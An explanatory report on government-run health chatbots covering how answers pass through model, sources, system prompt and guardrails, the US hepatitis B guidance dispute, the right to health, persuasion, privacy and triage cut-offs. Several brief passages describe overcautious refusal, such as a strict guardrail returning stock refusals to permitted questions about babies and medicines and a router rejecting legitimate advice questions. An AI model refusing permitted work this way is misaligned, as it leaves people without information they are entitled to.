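# Government-run health chatbots: public health duties, citizens' rights and accountability

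## What is a government-run health chatbot, and how does it produce an answer?

A government-run health chatbot is a conversational system that a public body offers to the public for health information, access to services or triage (sorting people by how urgently they need care and which service should see them). The public body may be a health ministry, a national health service or a regional hospital network. It rarely builds the whole system. Most newer services contain a large language model, a program that writes an answer to whatever a user asks. A developer, usually a private company, has trained the model on very large amounts of text. The service still counts as government-run, whoever built the model, because the public body offers it under its own name.

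### From scripts to language models

Many health authorities ran chatbots during the COVID-19 pandemic, and most followed a script. On the WhatsApp line that the World Health Organization opened in March 2020, users typed a number from a menu and received a message that staff had written beforehand. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a coronavirus self-checker that asked a fixed series of questions about symptoms and then gave one of a fixed set of recommendations.

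An official could therefore read and approve every line the bot could output. When the advice changed, staff edited the message and every later user got the new one. But a person whose worry was not on the menu got nothing useful, and each new language meant translating the whole script.

With a language model, a parent can ask a question in her own words instead of choosing from a menu. She can misspell words, write in Hindi or French, and ask a follow-up. The agency can't approve these replies in advance, because the model composes each one when the question is asked. There is usually some randomness in the wording, so two people who type the same question can read different replies. Staff instead approve the system's documents, instructions and checks, and test samples of the output. They can still use fixed replies for the cases they fear most, such as a message about suicide.

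### Four uses and what goes wrong in each

When a chatbot gives general information, the danger is that users will act on a false or outdated statement, and the same error can reach everyone who asks. Gounder reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026, answers questions on health and many other topics and promises "simple answers only from official government sources".

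Finding or booking a service turns on administrative facts: whether a person is eligible, which clinic is open, whether the appointment exists. An error can cost someone an insurance card or a place in the queue, but it tends to come to light and staff can often repair it. India's Ayushman Sarathi, a WhatsApp chatbot for the public health insurance scheme PM-JAY, lets people check their eligibility, apply for a card and register grievances, according to IANS's *JP Nadda launches Ayushman Sarathi WhatsApp Chatbot, unified Drug Registry* (2026). (The announcement describes direct links to the scheme's own systems and mentions no language model, so this one may be closer to the scripted kind.)

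*NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is adding a tool to the NHS App that will direct patients in England to a GP, a pharmacy or A&E, starting with 200,000 people in the first year. Sending someone with a heart attack to a pharmacy delays treatment and may cause irreversible harm, while sending too many people with colds to A&E makes everyone there wait longer.

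Chatbots that explain a patient's own care carry different risks. An answer that is true in general can be wrong for a patient whose surgeon has told her something else, and her questions alone reveal what treatment she is having. In the Canadian province of New Brunswick, cardiac, surgical and maternity patients of Horizon Health Network can ask questions through Seamless Answers, a tool inside the care app SeamlessMD, according to EconoTimes' *New Brunswick Health Networks Add AI Answers to Patient Care Apps*.

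A conversation can move from one category to another. A parent might ask for information about a vaccine, then add that her baby has turned yellow and will not feed. She now needs triage, whether or not the designers planned for it.

### The layers between a question and its answer

Several components act on a question before the user reads a reply, and different people control them.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
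| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Writes the text of the answer | The developer; the public body chooses the model and, where the contract allows, the version |
| Source corpus | The set of documents from which the chatbot may draw its answers | The public body, or a supplier whose library it adopts |
| Retrieval | Finds passages in the source corpus and gives them to the model, so that it answers from them | The engineers who build the service, in-house or at a contractor |
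| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see | The operator of the service |
| Guardrails | Separate checks that block, alter or redirect a question or an answer | The operator, often with the developer's tools |
| Escalation | Passes a conversation to a human or an emergency service | The health service, which has to staff the other end |
| Screen | Shows the answer, with or without sources, dates and warnings | The designers of the website or app |

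Two services that use the same product can divide control differently. Horizon's version of Seamless Answers draws on the education library of the supplier, SeamlessMD. The province's other network, Vitalité, told the public that its version uses resources approved by its own clinical teams. America.gov's model layer involves two companies. The site's lead developer, Joe Gebbia, said that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped build it (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*).

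### One question through all the layers

A parent in the United States might ask a government-run health chatbot, "Does my newborn need the hepatitis B vaccine?" The virus attacks the liver and can pass from mother to child during birth. *Hepatitis B Cases Could Surge Under New Vaccine Guidelines, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that up to 90% of babies infected before their first birthday develop a chronic infection. US authorities began recommending routine vaccination for all infants in 1991, and later specified a first dose within 24 hours of birth. In December 2025, the CDC dropped that advice for babies whose mothers test negative.

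In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the change, which restored the earlier recommendation while the litigation continued (Levin-Scherz, *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*, 3 December 2026). The order may not last, because appeal judges who heard the case in October questioned its basis (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). Official guidance means health advice that a public body has published and that is in force when the user asks. In early December 2026, that was the older advice to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B within a day of birth.

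A language model working alone produces its answer from patterns in its training text. Because the American advice hardly changed for decades, most of that text supports the answer "yes, within 24 hours". A model whose training stopped before December 2025 would have learned nothing about the CDC's change or the ruling that blocked it, so its answer in December 2026 would be right only by luck. A newer version trained on a year of argument over the advice might hedge. An upgrade by the developer can therefore change the answer even if the health agency changes nothing.

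**The source corpus.** The model's answer to the parent's question about the hepatitis B vaccine depends on which documents the operator includes, even if the model follows them faithfully. If the corpus holds only the *Fact Sheet* that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) last reviewed on 16 December 2025, the answer depends on the mother's test. If she is negative, parents and clinicians may decide together whether to vaccinate at birth or later. If the corpus holds only CDC's *Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2024), updated in September 2025, the answer is yes, because its list of recommendations begins with "all infants", though it gives no hour for the first dose. A third federal document, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), is a presidential order of 10 August 2026 that lists the vaccine under high-risk groups and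 under shared decision-making, but not among those for all children. If the operator had also included professional bodies, the parent could read the advice of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which the Public Health Communications Collaborative (2025) summarises as a first dose within 24 hours.

To retrieve relevant text, a typical system cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same to the question, then picks the handful of passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Where the cuts fall can change the answer. In the HHS fact sheet, one bullet point covers the flexibility for mothers who test negative, and another contains the instruction to vaccinate within 12 hours if the mother is positive or her status is unknown. If a cut separates them and only the first reaches the model, a mother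 who was never tested may read that she can delay the dose.

Conflicts between documents are harder to handle. Preferring the newest document would fail badly here, because the CDC page is the oldest of the three federal documents but the only one that matches the guidance in force. The fact sheet is newer, and the presidential order is the newest. In *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026), the law professor Dorit Reiss explains that an executive order can instruct agencies but cannot itself rewrite the vaccine schedule. Retrieval software could not work that out from the dates, so a person who follows the litigation has to mark which document reflects current guidance.

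Suppose the operator writes a system prompt telling the model to follow the CDC schedule as the courts have left it, ask for the mother's test result, and put the recommendation in the first sentence. The parent reads "yes, within 24 hours", followed by a question about her test. If the operator instead tells the model to present vaccination as a choice for families and their doctors, the reply may well open with a suggestion to talk to a clinician, with the recommendation coming later, if it appears at all, even though the model and the passages are the same. Models usually follow such instructions, but not always, which is one reason for having separate checks.

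A guardrail is often a smaller program that classifies text. A strict one might treat any question about a baby and a medicine as a request for personal medical advice, and return a standard refusal with a telephone number. Another might compare the finished answer with the retrieved passages and block any claim they do not support. This would catch an invented dosing interval, but not an accurate summary of the wrong page.

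People outside the agency can rarely tell which layer of a chatbot has changed. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that America.gov's chatbot stopped answering certain political questions soon after its launch. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported that some users got answers where others got refusals. A new guardrail, a new line in the system prompt, or a narrower source corpus that had reached only some users could produce that pattern.

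**Escalation.** If the parent adds that she tested positive and that the baby, born at home, is nine hours old, HHS's 12-hour limit leaves three hours for the injection. The chatbot then needs to connect her with a person who can arrange it, because correct information alone won't get the baby vaccinated. Staff also need to be available outside regular business hours, when Vitalité reported receiving 65% of the questions to its tool.

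Vitalité's on-screen answers name their sources and link to the original documents. With a link and a date, the parent in our example could see that the advice dates from December 2025 and might look for something newer. Without them, the advice would appear current.

### Why a state service differs from a commercial one

A commercial chatbot might give the parent the same answer, but on a government site the answer carries official authority. She will take it as the health authority's advice, and she has good reason to when the site promises official sources and cites federal health agencies. A mistake in that answer amounts to a false statement of government policy.

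Many users also have no alternative. Someone who dislikes one commercial chatbot can switch to another, but no rival service can issue a PM-JAY card. Washenko (2026) reported in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* that the Trump administration wants America.gov to be the main portal for federal services, although Legum noted that at launch the site was not connected to the agencies' own services. How much people have to rely on a government chatbot will depend on whether offices and telephone lines stay open alongside it.

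The state service is also subject to public law, which covers equal treatment by public bodies, access to official records and court review of official decisions. Citizens' rights here are what a person can claim against the state: care, accurate information, privacy, equal treatment, reasons for decisions and a remedy. Many of these rights also belong to residents who are not citizens. Official advice does not always create an enforceable right. The August order on vaccines, for example, ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right enforceable against the United States.

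The competing consideration is the public health mandate, the duty and legal power of a public body to protect the health of a whole population. This mandate makes the wording of advice very important. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, modelled 3.6 million American babies over 20 years and compared vaccination policies for those whose mothers test negative for hepatitis B. Compared with vaccinating all newborns at birth, a delay to two months would raise chronic infections by 19%, and shared decision-making would raise them by 83%, according to WJTN's *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable*. These are projections about national recommendations, and nobody has measured how a chatbot's phrasing affects uptake. Still, a health authority has an obvious reason to care whether thousands of parents first read "yes"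 or "discuss it with your doctor".

Alignment means making a system do what the people entitled to direct it intend, within the limits set by other people's rights. For a state health chatbot, it can be difficult to determine who is entitled to direct it. In the hepatitis B case, the president has issued one list, the CDC sets the schedule after advice from an expert committee, and a court has held that the agency acted unlawfully when it skipped that committee. A chatbot that followed the president's list exactly would contradict the guidance in force. Even when it is clear which authority the chatbot should follow, the parent has rights regarding the answer, including the right to an accurate account of the risks and of what remains her decision.

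## What should the chatbot do when public health goals and a person's rights conflict?

The parent who asks about hepatitis B wants an answer for one baby, while the health authority wants to protect as many babies as possible. One reply usually serves both. For cases where it doesn't, the operator has to decide in advance which aim comes first, because the choice goes into a system prompt or guardrail and applies to everyone who asks.

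### What the right to health demands

International law treats public health and individual rights as parts of a single right, the right to health. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights sets out this right. Most countries have ratified the treaty; the United States has signed but not ratified it. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interprets the right in *General Comment No. 14* (2000). General comments do not bind states by themselves, but the Committee relies on them when it reviews a government's record.

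The right to health combines freedoms, including control of one's own body and freedom from treatment without consent, with entitlements to care and information. It is not a right to be healthy, because no state could guarantee that. The Committee describes four elements of the right, and each applies fairly directly to a chatbot.

| Element | What the Committee requires | What it could mean for a chatbot |
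| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Enough working facilities, staff and medicines | The clinic it recommends is open and has room |
| Accessibility | Services within reach of everyone, affordable and free of discrimination; freedom to seek and receive health information | It works in the user's language, and people without a smartphone have another route |
| Acceptability | Respect for medical ethics, culture and confidentiality | It does not expose what a user has disclosed |
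| Quality | Scientifically and medically appropriate care | Its answers match current evidence |

On the Committee's reading, governments must provide immunisation against the major infectious diseases, run information campaigns and support people in "making informed choices about their health". Governments may not censor, withhold or intentionally misrepresent health information. A state can limit a right to protect public health, but it must show that the limit is lawful, that it is strictly necessary and that no less restrictive measure would work. The limit should also be temporary and open to review.

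The Committee wrote those tests with severe measures in mind, such as detaining people who have infectious diseases. For milder ones, policymakers often use the "intervention ladder" from *Public health* (2007), a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body. The ladder ranks measures by how far they intrude on choice, and more intrusive measures need stronger justification. On the lowest rung, the government does nothing or only monitors. The next rungs are providing information, enabling a choice (by opening a clinic nearby, for example), changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives, restricting choice and, at the top, removing it.

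A single chatbot reply can fall on several rungs of the ladder. Telling the parent the risks of hepatitis B informs her, offering an appointment enables a choice, and booking one unless she objects changes the default. The lack of a separate rung for persuasion is a gap, because an argument fitted to one mother's stated fears intrudes more than a poster with the same facts, yet both would count as information.

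*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the ladder assumes people are freest when the state leaves them alone, although some interventions increase a person's autonomy. A clear recommendation may do that for a parent who has found only disagreement online. Angus Dawson, in *Snakes and ladders*, goes further and argues that the model is likely to produce poor decisions. It is probably safest to use the ladder to notice how intrusive a design is, and to argue separately about whether the intrusion is justified.

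WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large multimodal models, which can take in images or speech as well as text. WHO asks governments to use law and regulation to ensure that health applications respect dignity, autonomy and privacy, whatever the technology's risks or benefits (the UN Innovation Network also notes this in its summary). So a ministry could not justify a breach of privacy on the grounds that the ministry had prevented infections. WHO gives governments the main responsibility for setting these standards, which is awkward when the government also runs the chatbot.

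### May a state chatbot persuade, or only inform?

Suppose a mother tells a state chatbot that she is putting off her daughter's vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. A chatbot designed only to inform would answer her questions, give the official recommendation and tell her where to get the vaccine. One designed to persuade would have standing instructions to try to change her mind.

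One argument for persuasion is that the daughter is the one who may get cancer, and the UN Committee makes a child's best interests a primary consideration in health programmes. The mother's claim to autonomy is weaker when she is deciding for someone else. Immunisation is also a duty of the state. The rumours the mother reads elsewhere come from people who feel no obligation to be balanced, and a health authority that only lists facts may leave the persuading to them.

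However, the mother came with a question and did not agree to be part of a campaign. Her consent to the vaccine means less if the chatbot selected facts to get her to agree. Critics also can't examine and dispute a private conversation as they could a public poster. An official who can write "encourage vaccination" into a system prompt can change it to "discourage" next year, and the dispute over hepatitis B shows that leaders within one government may want different things. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes a survey in which about half of American adults trusted the CDC's advice in 2025, down from 75% in 2022. People who discover that an official chatbot was trying to persuade them may trust official advice even less.

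Much depends on whether chatbots persuade people better than what agencies already do. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, tested this on 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine who hadn't received it or whose vaccination status the parent didn't know. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group saw no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of material from their own country's health authority. The other two groups spent at least three minutes with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version wrote in the model's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet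 points, and the other kept to three conversational sentences at a time.

Before the experiment, parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at an average of 27 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows each group's gain, in points on that scale, over the parents who saw no message.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
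| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

At 45 days, only the written material still had a statistically clear effect. Its lead of two or three points over the chatbots could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that it worked better than they did. The trial was also smaller than planned, and more people dropped out of the chatbot groups. About 81% of people in those groups answered the first question after the conversation, compared with 90% of those who saw no message. Still, the result does little to support using chatbots to persuade people. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test."

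No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who saw no message. The follow-up was short and few children were vaccinated, so the study may have missed a modest effect on behaviour. In the baseline survey, parents rated side effects highest among their reasons for not vaccinating, just ahead of the view that vaccination is a family decision. For some of them, the chatbot's assigned task was presumably to overcome the view that the choice was theirs.

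An experiment in Kenya and Nigeria had more favorable results for conversational chatbots. Leah Rosenzweig and Molly Offer-Westort recruited Facebook users who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine and gave them a scripted chatbot. They first tested several replies to each common concern and chose the best ones based on the results. Then they compared the improved chatbot with one that delivered fixed messages in the style of a public service announcement. According to the Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?*, the improved chatbot increased willingness and intentions to get vaccinated more than the fixed messages did, especially among people who had been most hesitant. The researchers did not verify whether anyone later got vaccinated.

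Informing people well arguably also means answering their actual concerns, so this result supports informing as well as persuading. The way of choosing replies is more troubling. If an agency keeps whichever reply most raises intentions, it could choose one that plays down a real side effect over a more balanced one. Someone would have to check every candidate reply for accuracy and completeness before the replies were compared.

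Two larger trials measured behaviour. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave parents in 90 school classes in China two weeks' access to a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on documents from Chinese health authorities. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, against 1.8% in 90 comparison classes. Most of these were bookings, as only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group had received a dose. Relative to the comparison group, parents' knowledge rose and more of them consulted a health professional (49% against 18%), but their stated willingness to vaccinate did not rise. The researchers also sent the chatbot group a reminder every four days, which may explain part of the effect.

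In the Argentine province of Chaco, a WhatsApp chatbot hardly argued for vaccination. It told people who had already had at least one COVID-19 vaccine that they were eligible for the next dose, found the nearest centre, asked them to pick a day and reminded them the day before. Among almost 250,000 people, it raised vaccination over four weeks by 1.6 percentage points compared with no message, and by 1 point compared with a plain reminder, according to The Communication Initiative's *A Behaviourally Informed Chatbot Increases Vaccination Rates in Argentina*. Most of these people did not object to vaccines, so the trial is little guide to how the mother in the example would respond, but it suggests that an agency can get more people vaccinated without trying to change their opinions.

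No study has yet compared how many people get vaccinated after using an informing or a persuading version of the same chatbot, with the same booking tools. Until one does, the evidence favours a chatbot that gives the official recommendation openly, answers objections when the user raises them and makes booking easy. It should disclose its purpose and should not keep pressing after a refusal. Disclosure need not make it ineffective. According to The Communication Initiative, a scripted chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines raised intentions to get vaccinated even though it offered a "Why should I trust you?" button that named the researchers, their funders and their goals. A measles outbreak would strengthen the case for pressing harder while it lasted.

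### What happens to what a user discloses?

A chatbot often needs sensitive information to give a safe answer. For example, advice about a common painkiller can change if the user is pregnant, and someone who asks about mixing a medicine with heroin may be admitting to something that is a crime in many countries. Public health goals and the user's rights conflict over what happens to this information after the chatbot replies.

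The health authority has a serious interest in keeping what users type. If forty people in one town describe the same rash over a weekend, staff who can see this may trace an outbreak days earlier. If they also had names, they could warn people those users had met. But what people type is weak evidence, since a question about gonorrhoea may concern a friend or a school essay. Users who expect the state to pass on their words may also lie or stay away. Those who are infected then get no advice about testing, which harms public health too. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that access to health information should not impair the confidentiality of a person's health data.

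The Committee's test of the least restrictive measure gives different results for different disclosures. District counts of an infection would usually be enough to detect an outbreak, though in a village a count of one may identify somebody. A named report can wait until a clinic has confirmed the disease, when the ordinary reporting rules apply. The chatbot's task is to get the person to that clinic. If a user describes symptoms of Ebola and says he is about to board a plane, the danger to others justifies transferring him to a human immediately, and the chatbot should tell him it is doing so.

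Pregnancy isn't contagious, so there is little public health reason to keep a record that a user is pregnant, and the record can do grave harm where the state prosecutes abortion. A general information service should use the information to answer the user and then delete it. A maternity ward's chatbot has more reason to keep it, because the clinicians already know about the pregnancy and the patient may want it kept.

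Drug use is a harder case. In an overdose, the chatbot has to ask where the user is so that an ambulance can find him. If he thinks the police will come too, he may close the chat instead of answering. The health service therefore needs to agree with the police before launch on what information they will receive, and the chatbot has to be able to tell users truthfully what that is.

The Committee explicitly says that states must not deny or limit equal access to preventive and curative care for asylum seekers or people in the country illegally. A chatbot that explains symptoms never needs a user's immigration status. One that checks eligibility for insurance might, but it can wait until that step to ask, after telling the user who will see the answer. Asking about citizenship on the opening screen would discourage some people from using the chatbot, even if no one stored the answer.

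A rule against using any personal data would go too far. Chaco's chatbot could tell people they were due a dose only because it used the government's vaccination records, and their phone numbers came from the health ministry's lists. It used the data to offer the same people a service, which is easier to defend than giving an immigration office something a user disclosed.

A promise to delete a conversation must also cover every copy of it. The model developer's servers and a contractor's error logs may hold copies, and a ministry that erases only its own has not kept the promise. Whether a user could enforce the promise depends on her country's privacy law.

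### Who gets the scarce appointment?

In triage, the conflict also involves other patients, because they compete for the same urgent appointments. The UN Committee accepts that resources limit what a state can provide, but it requires the state to show that it has made every effort with the resources it has. It does not accept scarcity as an excuse for discrimination.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people use a triage chatbot, and 1,000 of them have an emergency. The chatbot gives each user a risk score and sends everyone above a cut-off to emergency care. Its sensitivity is the share of real emergencies it recognises, and its specificity is the share of people without an emergency whom it correctly directs elsewhere. Setting the cut-off forces a choice, because lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

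| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 80% | 60% |
| Emergencies recognised | 950 | 990 |
| Emergencies missed | 50 | 10 |
| People sent needlessly | 19,800 | 39,600 |

There are so many needless visits because 99,000 of the users have no emergency, so even a modest error rate among them sends many people to hospital. The lower cut-off finds 40 more emergencies but causes 19,800 more needless visits, or 495 for each extra emergency found. An agency that keeps the higher cut-off has in effect decided that missing one emergency is less bad than causing 495 needless visits.

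Research could inform that judgment by showing how many of the missed patients would die, how many would notice they were getting worse and call an ambulance anyway, and how much lost pay and worry a needless visit causes. But it can't determine how many lost days of work equal a death. That is a value judgment, and if the health ministry doesn't make it, an engineer will make it when setting the cut-off. England's NHS faces the same choice with the new triage tool in the NHS App. A better model could reduce both missed patients and needless visits, but the agency would still have to choose a cut-off.

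The more cautious setting, the lower cut-off, can be less safe when hospitals are short of capacity. Suppose the hospitals can see only 25,000 of these people in time and cannot tell on arrival who is urgent. With the higher cut-off, 20,750 people come and all 950 recognised emergencies get prompt care. With the lower one, 40,590 people come for the 25,000 places, and only about 610 of the 990 recognised emergencies are seen in time. The loss would be smaller in real hospitals, where nurses sort patients at the door, but a ministry still cannot choose the cut-off sensibly without knowing how many people the hospitals can take.

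An average can also hide a much higher miss rate in one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 emergencies happen to speakers of a minority language, and the chatbot misses 20 of those and 30 of the other 900. Overall sensitivity is still 95%, but the chatbot is six times as likely to miss a minority speaker's emergency. The Committee counts access without discrimination among the core obligations that a state must meet whatever its resources, so the agency could not use the average to justify this disparity. It would have to fix the chatbot for those users or send more of them straight to a human.

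The chatbot should keep its medical advice separate from information about whether appointments are available. It can tell a woman that she ought to see a GP within three days, that her surgery has nothing until next week, and where else she could go in the meantime. If it tells her that she doesn't need an appointment in order to save one for someone else, and she does need it, the state has misrepresented information vital to her health, which the Committee treats as a violation of the right to health.

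## How is a public health duty turned into instructions for a chatbot?

A law may require a health authority to immunise children and inform their parents, but that is too general for an engineer to build a chatbot from. Officials have to turn the duty into instructions precise enough for a tester to check whether the chatbot followed them. Many of the choices they make in doing so seem technical but determine who gets help.

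### From the duty to a specification

The work usually starts with a statement of the system's intended purpose. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices*, a guide for developers in England, lists four elements for this statement: the device's structure and function, the intended population, the intended user and the environment of use. The population and the user can differ. For example, parents might use a vaccine chatbot on behalf of children under five.

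Suppose a regional authority writes that its chatbot's purpose is to give parents the official vaccine schedule, explain benefits and side effects, and book appointments. That purpose doesn't include assessing sick children, but parents will ask about them anyway, so the specification also has to cover questions outside the purpose. The table shows what the authority might write, using figures invented for this example.

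| Decision | Instruction | Test before launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted topics | Vaccines, side effects, eligibility and clinics | Other questions lead to a named service |
| Source corpus | Pages from the national immunisation programme, each with an owner, a review date and a legal status | Every answer links to a page in force |
| Conflicting guidance | The schedule in force outranks speeches and press releases; the immunisation lead settles the rest | Staff plant conflicting pages and check the answers |
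| Withdrawn guidance | Staff remove a page within four hours | Staff withdraw a page and time its disappearance |
| System prompt | Give the recommendation first, then the risks and the parent's right to decline | Clinicians compare answers with the schedule |
| Refusals | Ask a clarifying question before refusing, and always offer a telephone number | Reviewers count permitted questions that got no answer |
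| Emergencies | Show a fixed message and offer a call for any listed danger sign | Nurses describe emergencies in many different wordings |
| Language and reading level | Five languages, at a reading age of 11 | Parents explain in their own words what they would do next |

The "legal status" entry covers cases like the American dispute over hepatitis B, where the newest document was not the one in force.

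Restricting a chatbot's sources does not prevent every error. In New Brunswick, Horizon's tool draws only on its supplier's library, which clinicians can read in full, and sends patients to their care team when a question falls outside it. The model can still misread an approved leaflet or use one that doesn't apply to the patient. Both of the province's networks reported that 94% of patients found the tool useful, but patients might well have said this about a wrong answer that sounded confident. EconoTimes noted that neither network had stated how many people the figure was based on or reported any accuracy or safety results.

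### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government guidance on any subject. It is not a health service, and in its first weeks people asked mostly about tax, driving and benefits. But the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, has described the chatbot's design in unusual detail.

The first prototype of the GOV.UK chatbot dates from July 2023 and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After colleagues across government had tried to make it fail, the team invited 1,000 people to use it. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that most survey respondents liked the chatbot, but its accuracy fell short of the standard required for GOV.UK. In a few cases it presented false information as fact, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK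 name, and a health authority should expect the same from its own users.

The next pilot opened in November 2024 to people who used GOV.UK to run a business (Government Digital Service, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). A smaller pilot followed in 2025 inside the GOV.UK phone app.

| Stage | People | Questions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not published | Nearly 70% of users found it useful (157 survey responses) |
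| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | Some people got no answer because of how they phrased the question |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 73% found it useful (45 survey responses) |
| First weeks of public use, from 26 March 2026 | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 | Performance level with the app pilot |

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose over this period from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% on the latest, but does not break the figures down by pilot. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, counting one as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content. Many of the failed answers were partly correct, so the remaining 10% could be mostly harmless omissions. In a health service, however, an omission can be dangerous, for example when an answer gives a dose but leaves out the warning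 about kidney disease. A health authority would have to grade errors by severity, because a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the chatbot has changed since its prototype, which worked with whole pages and sometimes failed on long ones. The current version splits pages into sections and keeps their headings, so that a passage about one group of people is still labelled with that group's name. The team filters out pages that contain personal data and weights the rest so that current and authoritative types of document rank higher. In a routing step, the model classifies each question as a greeting, a request for advice or something that GOV.UK content can answer. One guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the finished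 answer. The answers now come from Anthropic's Claude models.

The team judged each change against six criteria: groundedness (whether the answer follows the retrieved pages); relevance and answer rate; factual accuracy; completeness; reliability; and "reputational safety" (whether the output is inappropriate or inaccurate). A health authority would need to add a criterion for harm to patients, which may be severe even when nobody hears about it and it doesn't damage the authority's reputation.

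Two of the team's other choices would also suit health less well. The team rules out fixes for particular questions because a site with so many pages needs changes that work everywhere. A vaccine chatbot covers far fewer topics, so its operator can write fixed replies to the fifty most dangerous questions. According to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), GOV.UK Chat also "does not attempt to provide advice". That is a sensible limit for tax, but "Should my baby have this vaccine?" is a request for advice, and the authority already has an official answer to it. A router copied from GOV.UK Chat might reject a question that the vaccine chatbot is meant to answer.

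Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in testing. The team would like to show each answer as the model writes it, but would first have to redesign some guardrails, because users would be reading text before it had been checked. If that text gave the wrong medicine dose, a correction two seconds later might come too late.

GOV.UK Chat officially launched on 14 May 2026. It remains a feature of the phone app, and Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) still listed it after an update in August 2026. The team planned to start testing ways to bring it to the website later in the year. When the pilots ended, the chatbot could not pass users to a department's staff, which a health chatbot would need to do before it could launch safely. The team is working on a way to do this.

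### Triage in the NHS App

England's new triage tool has a far riskier purpose. The government's 10 Year Health Plan promised a feature called My NHS GP that would ask patients follow-up questions about the symptoms they describe and give personalised guidance on non-urgent problems. Liz Clow, NHS England's director of digital products, defended it in March 2026, saying the NHS could not afford to keep meeting demand in the old ways, according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*.

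The NHS App's AI triage tool adapts its questions to the patient's replies and can ask for photographs, but it's less clear who makes the final decision. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a tool that writes a summary, which a clinician reviews before anyone contacts the patient by phone or text. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes a tool that either gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities or itself directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care. These are two different intended purposes. A clinician who reads every summary can catch a heart attack the tool missed, but if the tool sends the patient straight to a pharmacy, the pharmacist may be the next person to notice it.

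Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients on four sites, ran the pilot. NHS England reported that 29% fewer people queued on the phone and that patient satisfaction held steady. It plans to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users of the app by April 2028. According to HTN, the first group will be in London. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the usual ways.

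The 29% figure is weak evidence for a national rollout. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether requests moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. A shorter phone queue also doesn't show that the tool is safe, because the queue would shrink just as much if the tool sent some seriously ill people to a pharmacy.

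In June 2025 the RCGP, the professional body for family doctors, insisted that any AI used to aid diagnosis in the app would need rigorous evaluation before patients used it. The Health Foundation, a think tank, found that only 49% of people it surveyed would use My NHS GP, and wants a long-term strategy for AI across the health system. After the July announcement, health leaders also worried about privacy and patients less confident with technology, according to a news extract from Patient Safety Learning (2026). Lynn Woolsey of the Royal College of Nursing called the rollout a potentially important step but warned against overstated claims about productivity.

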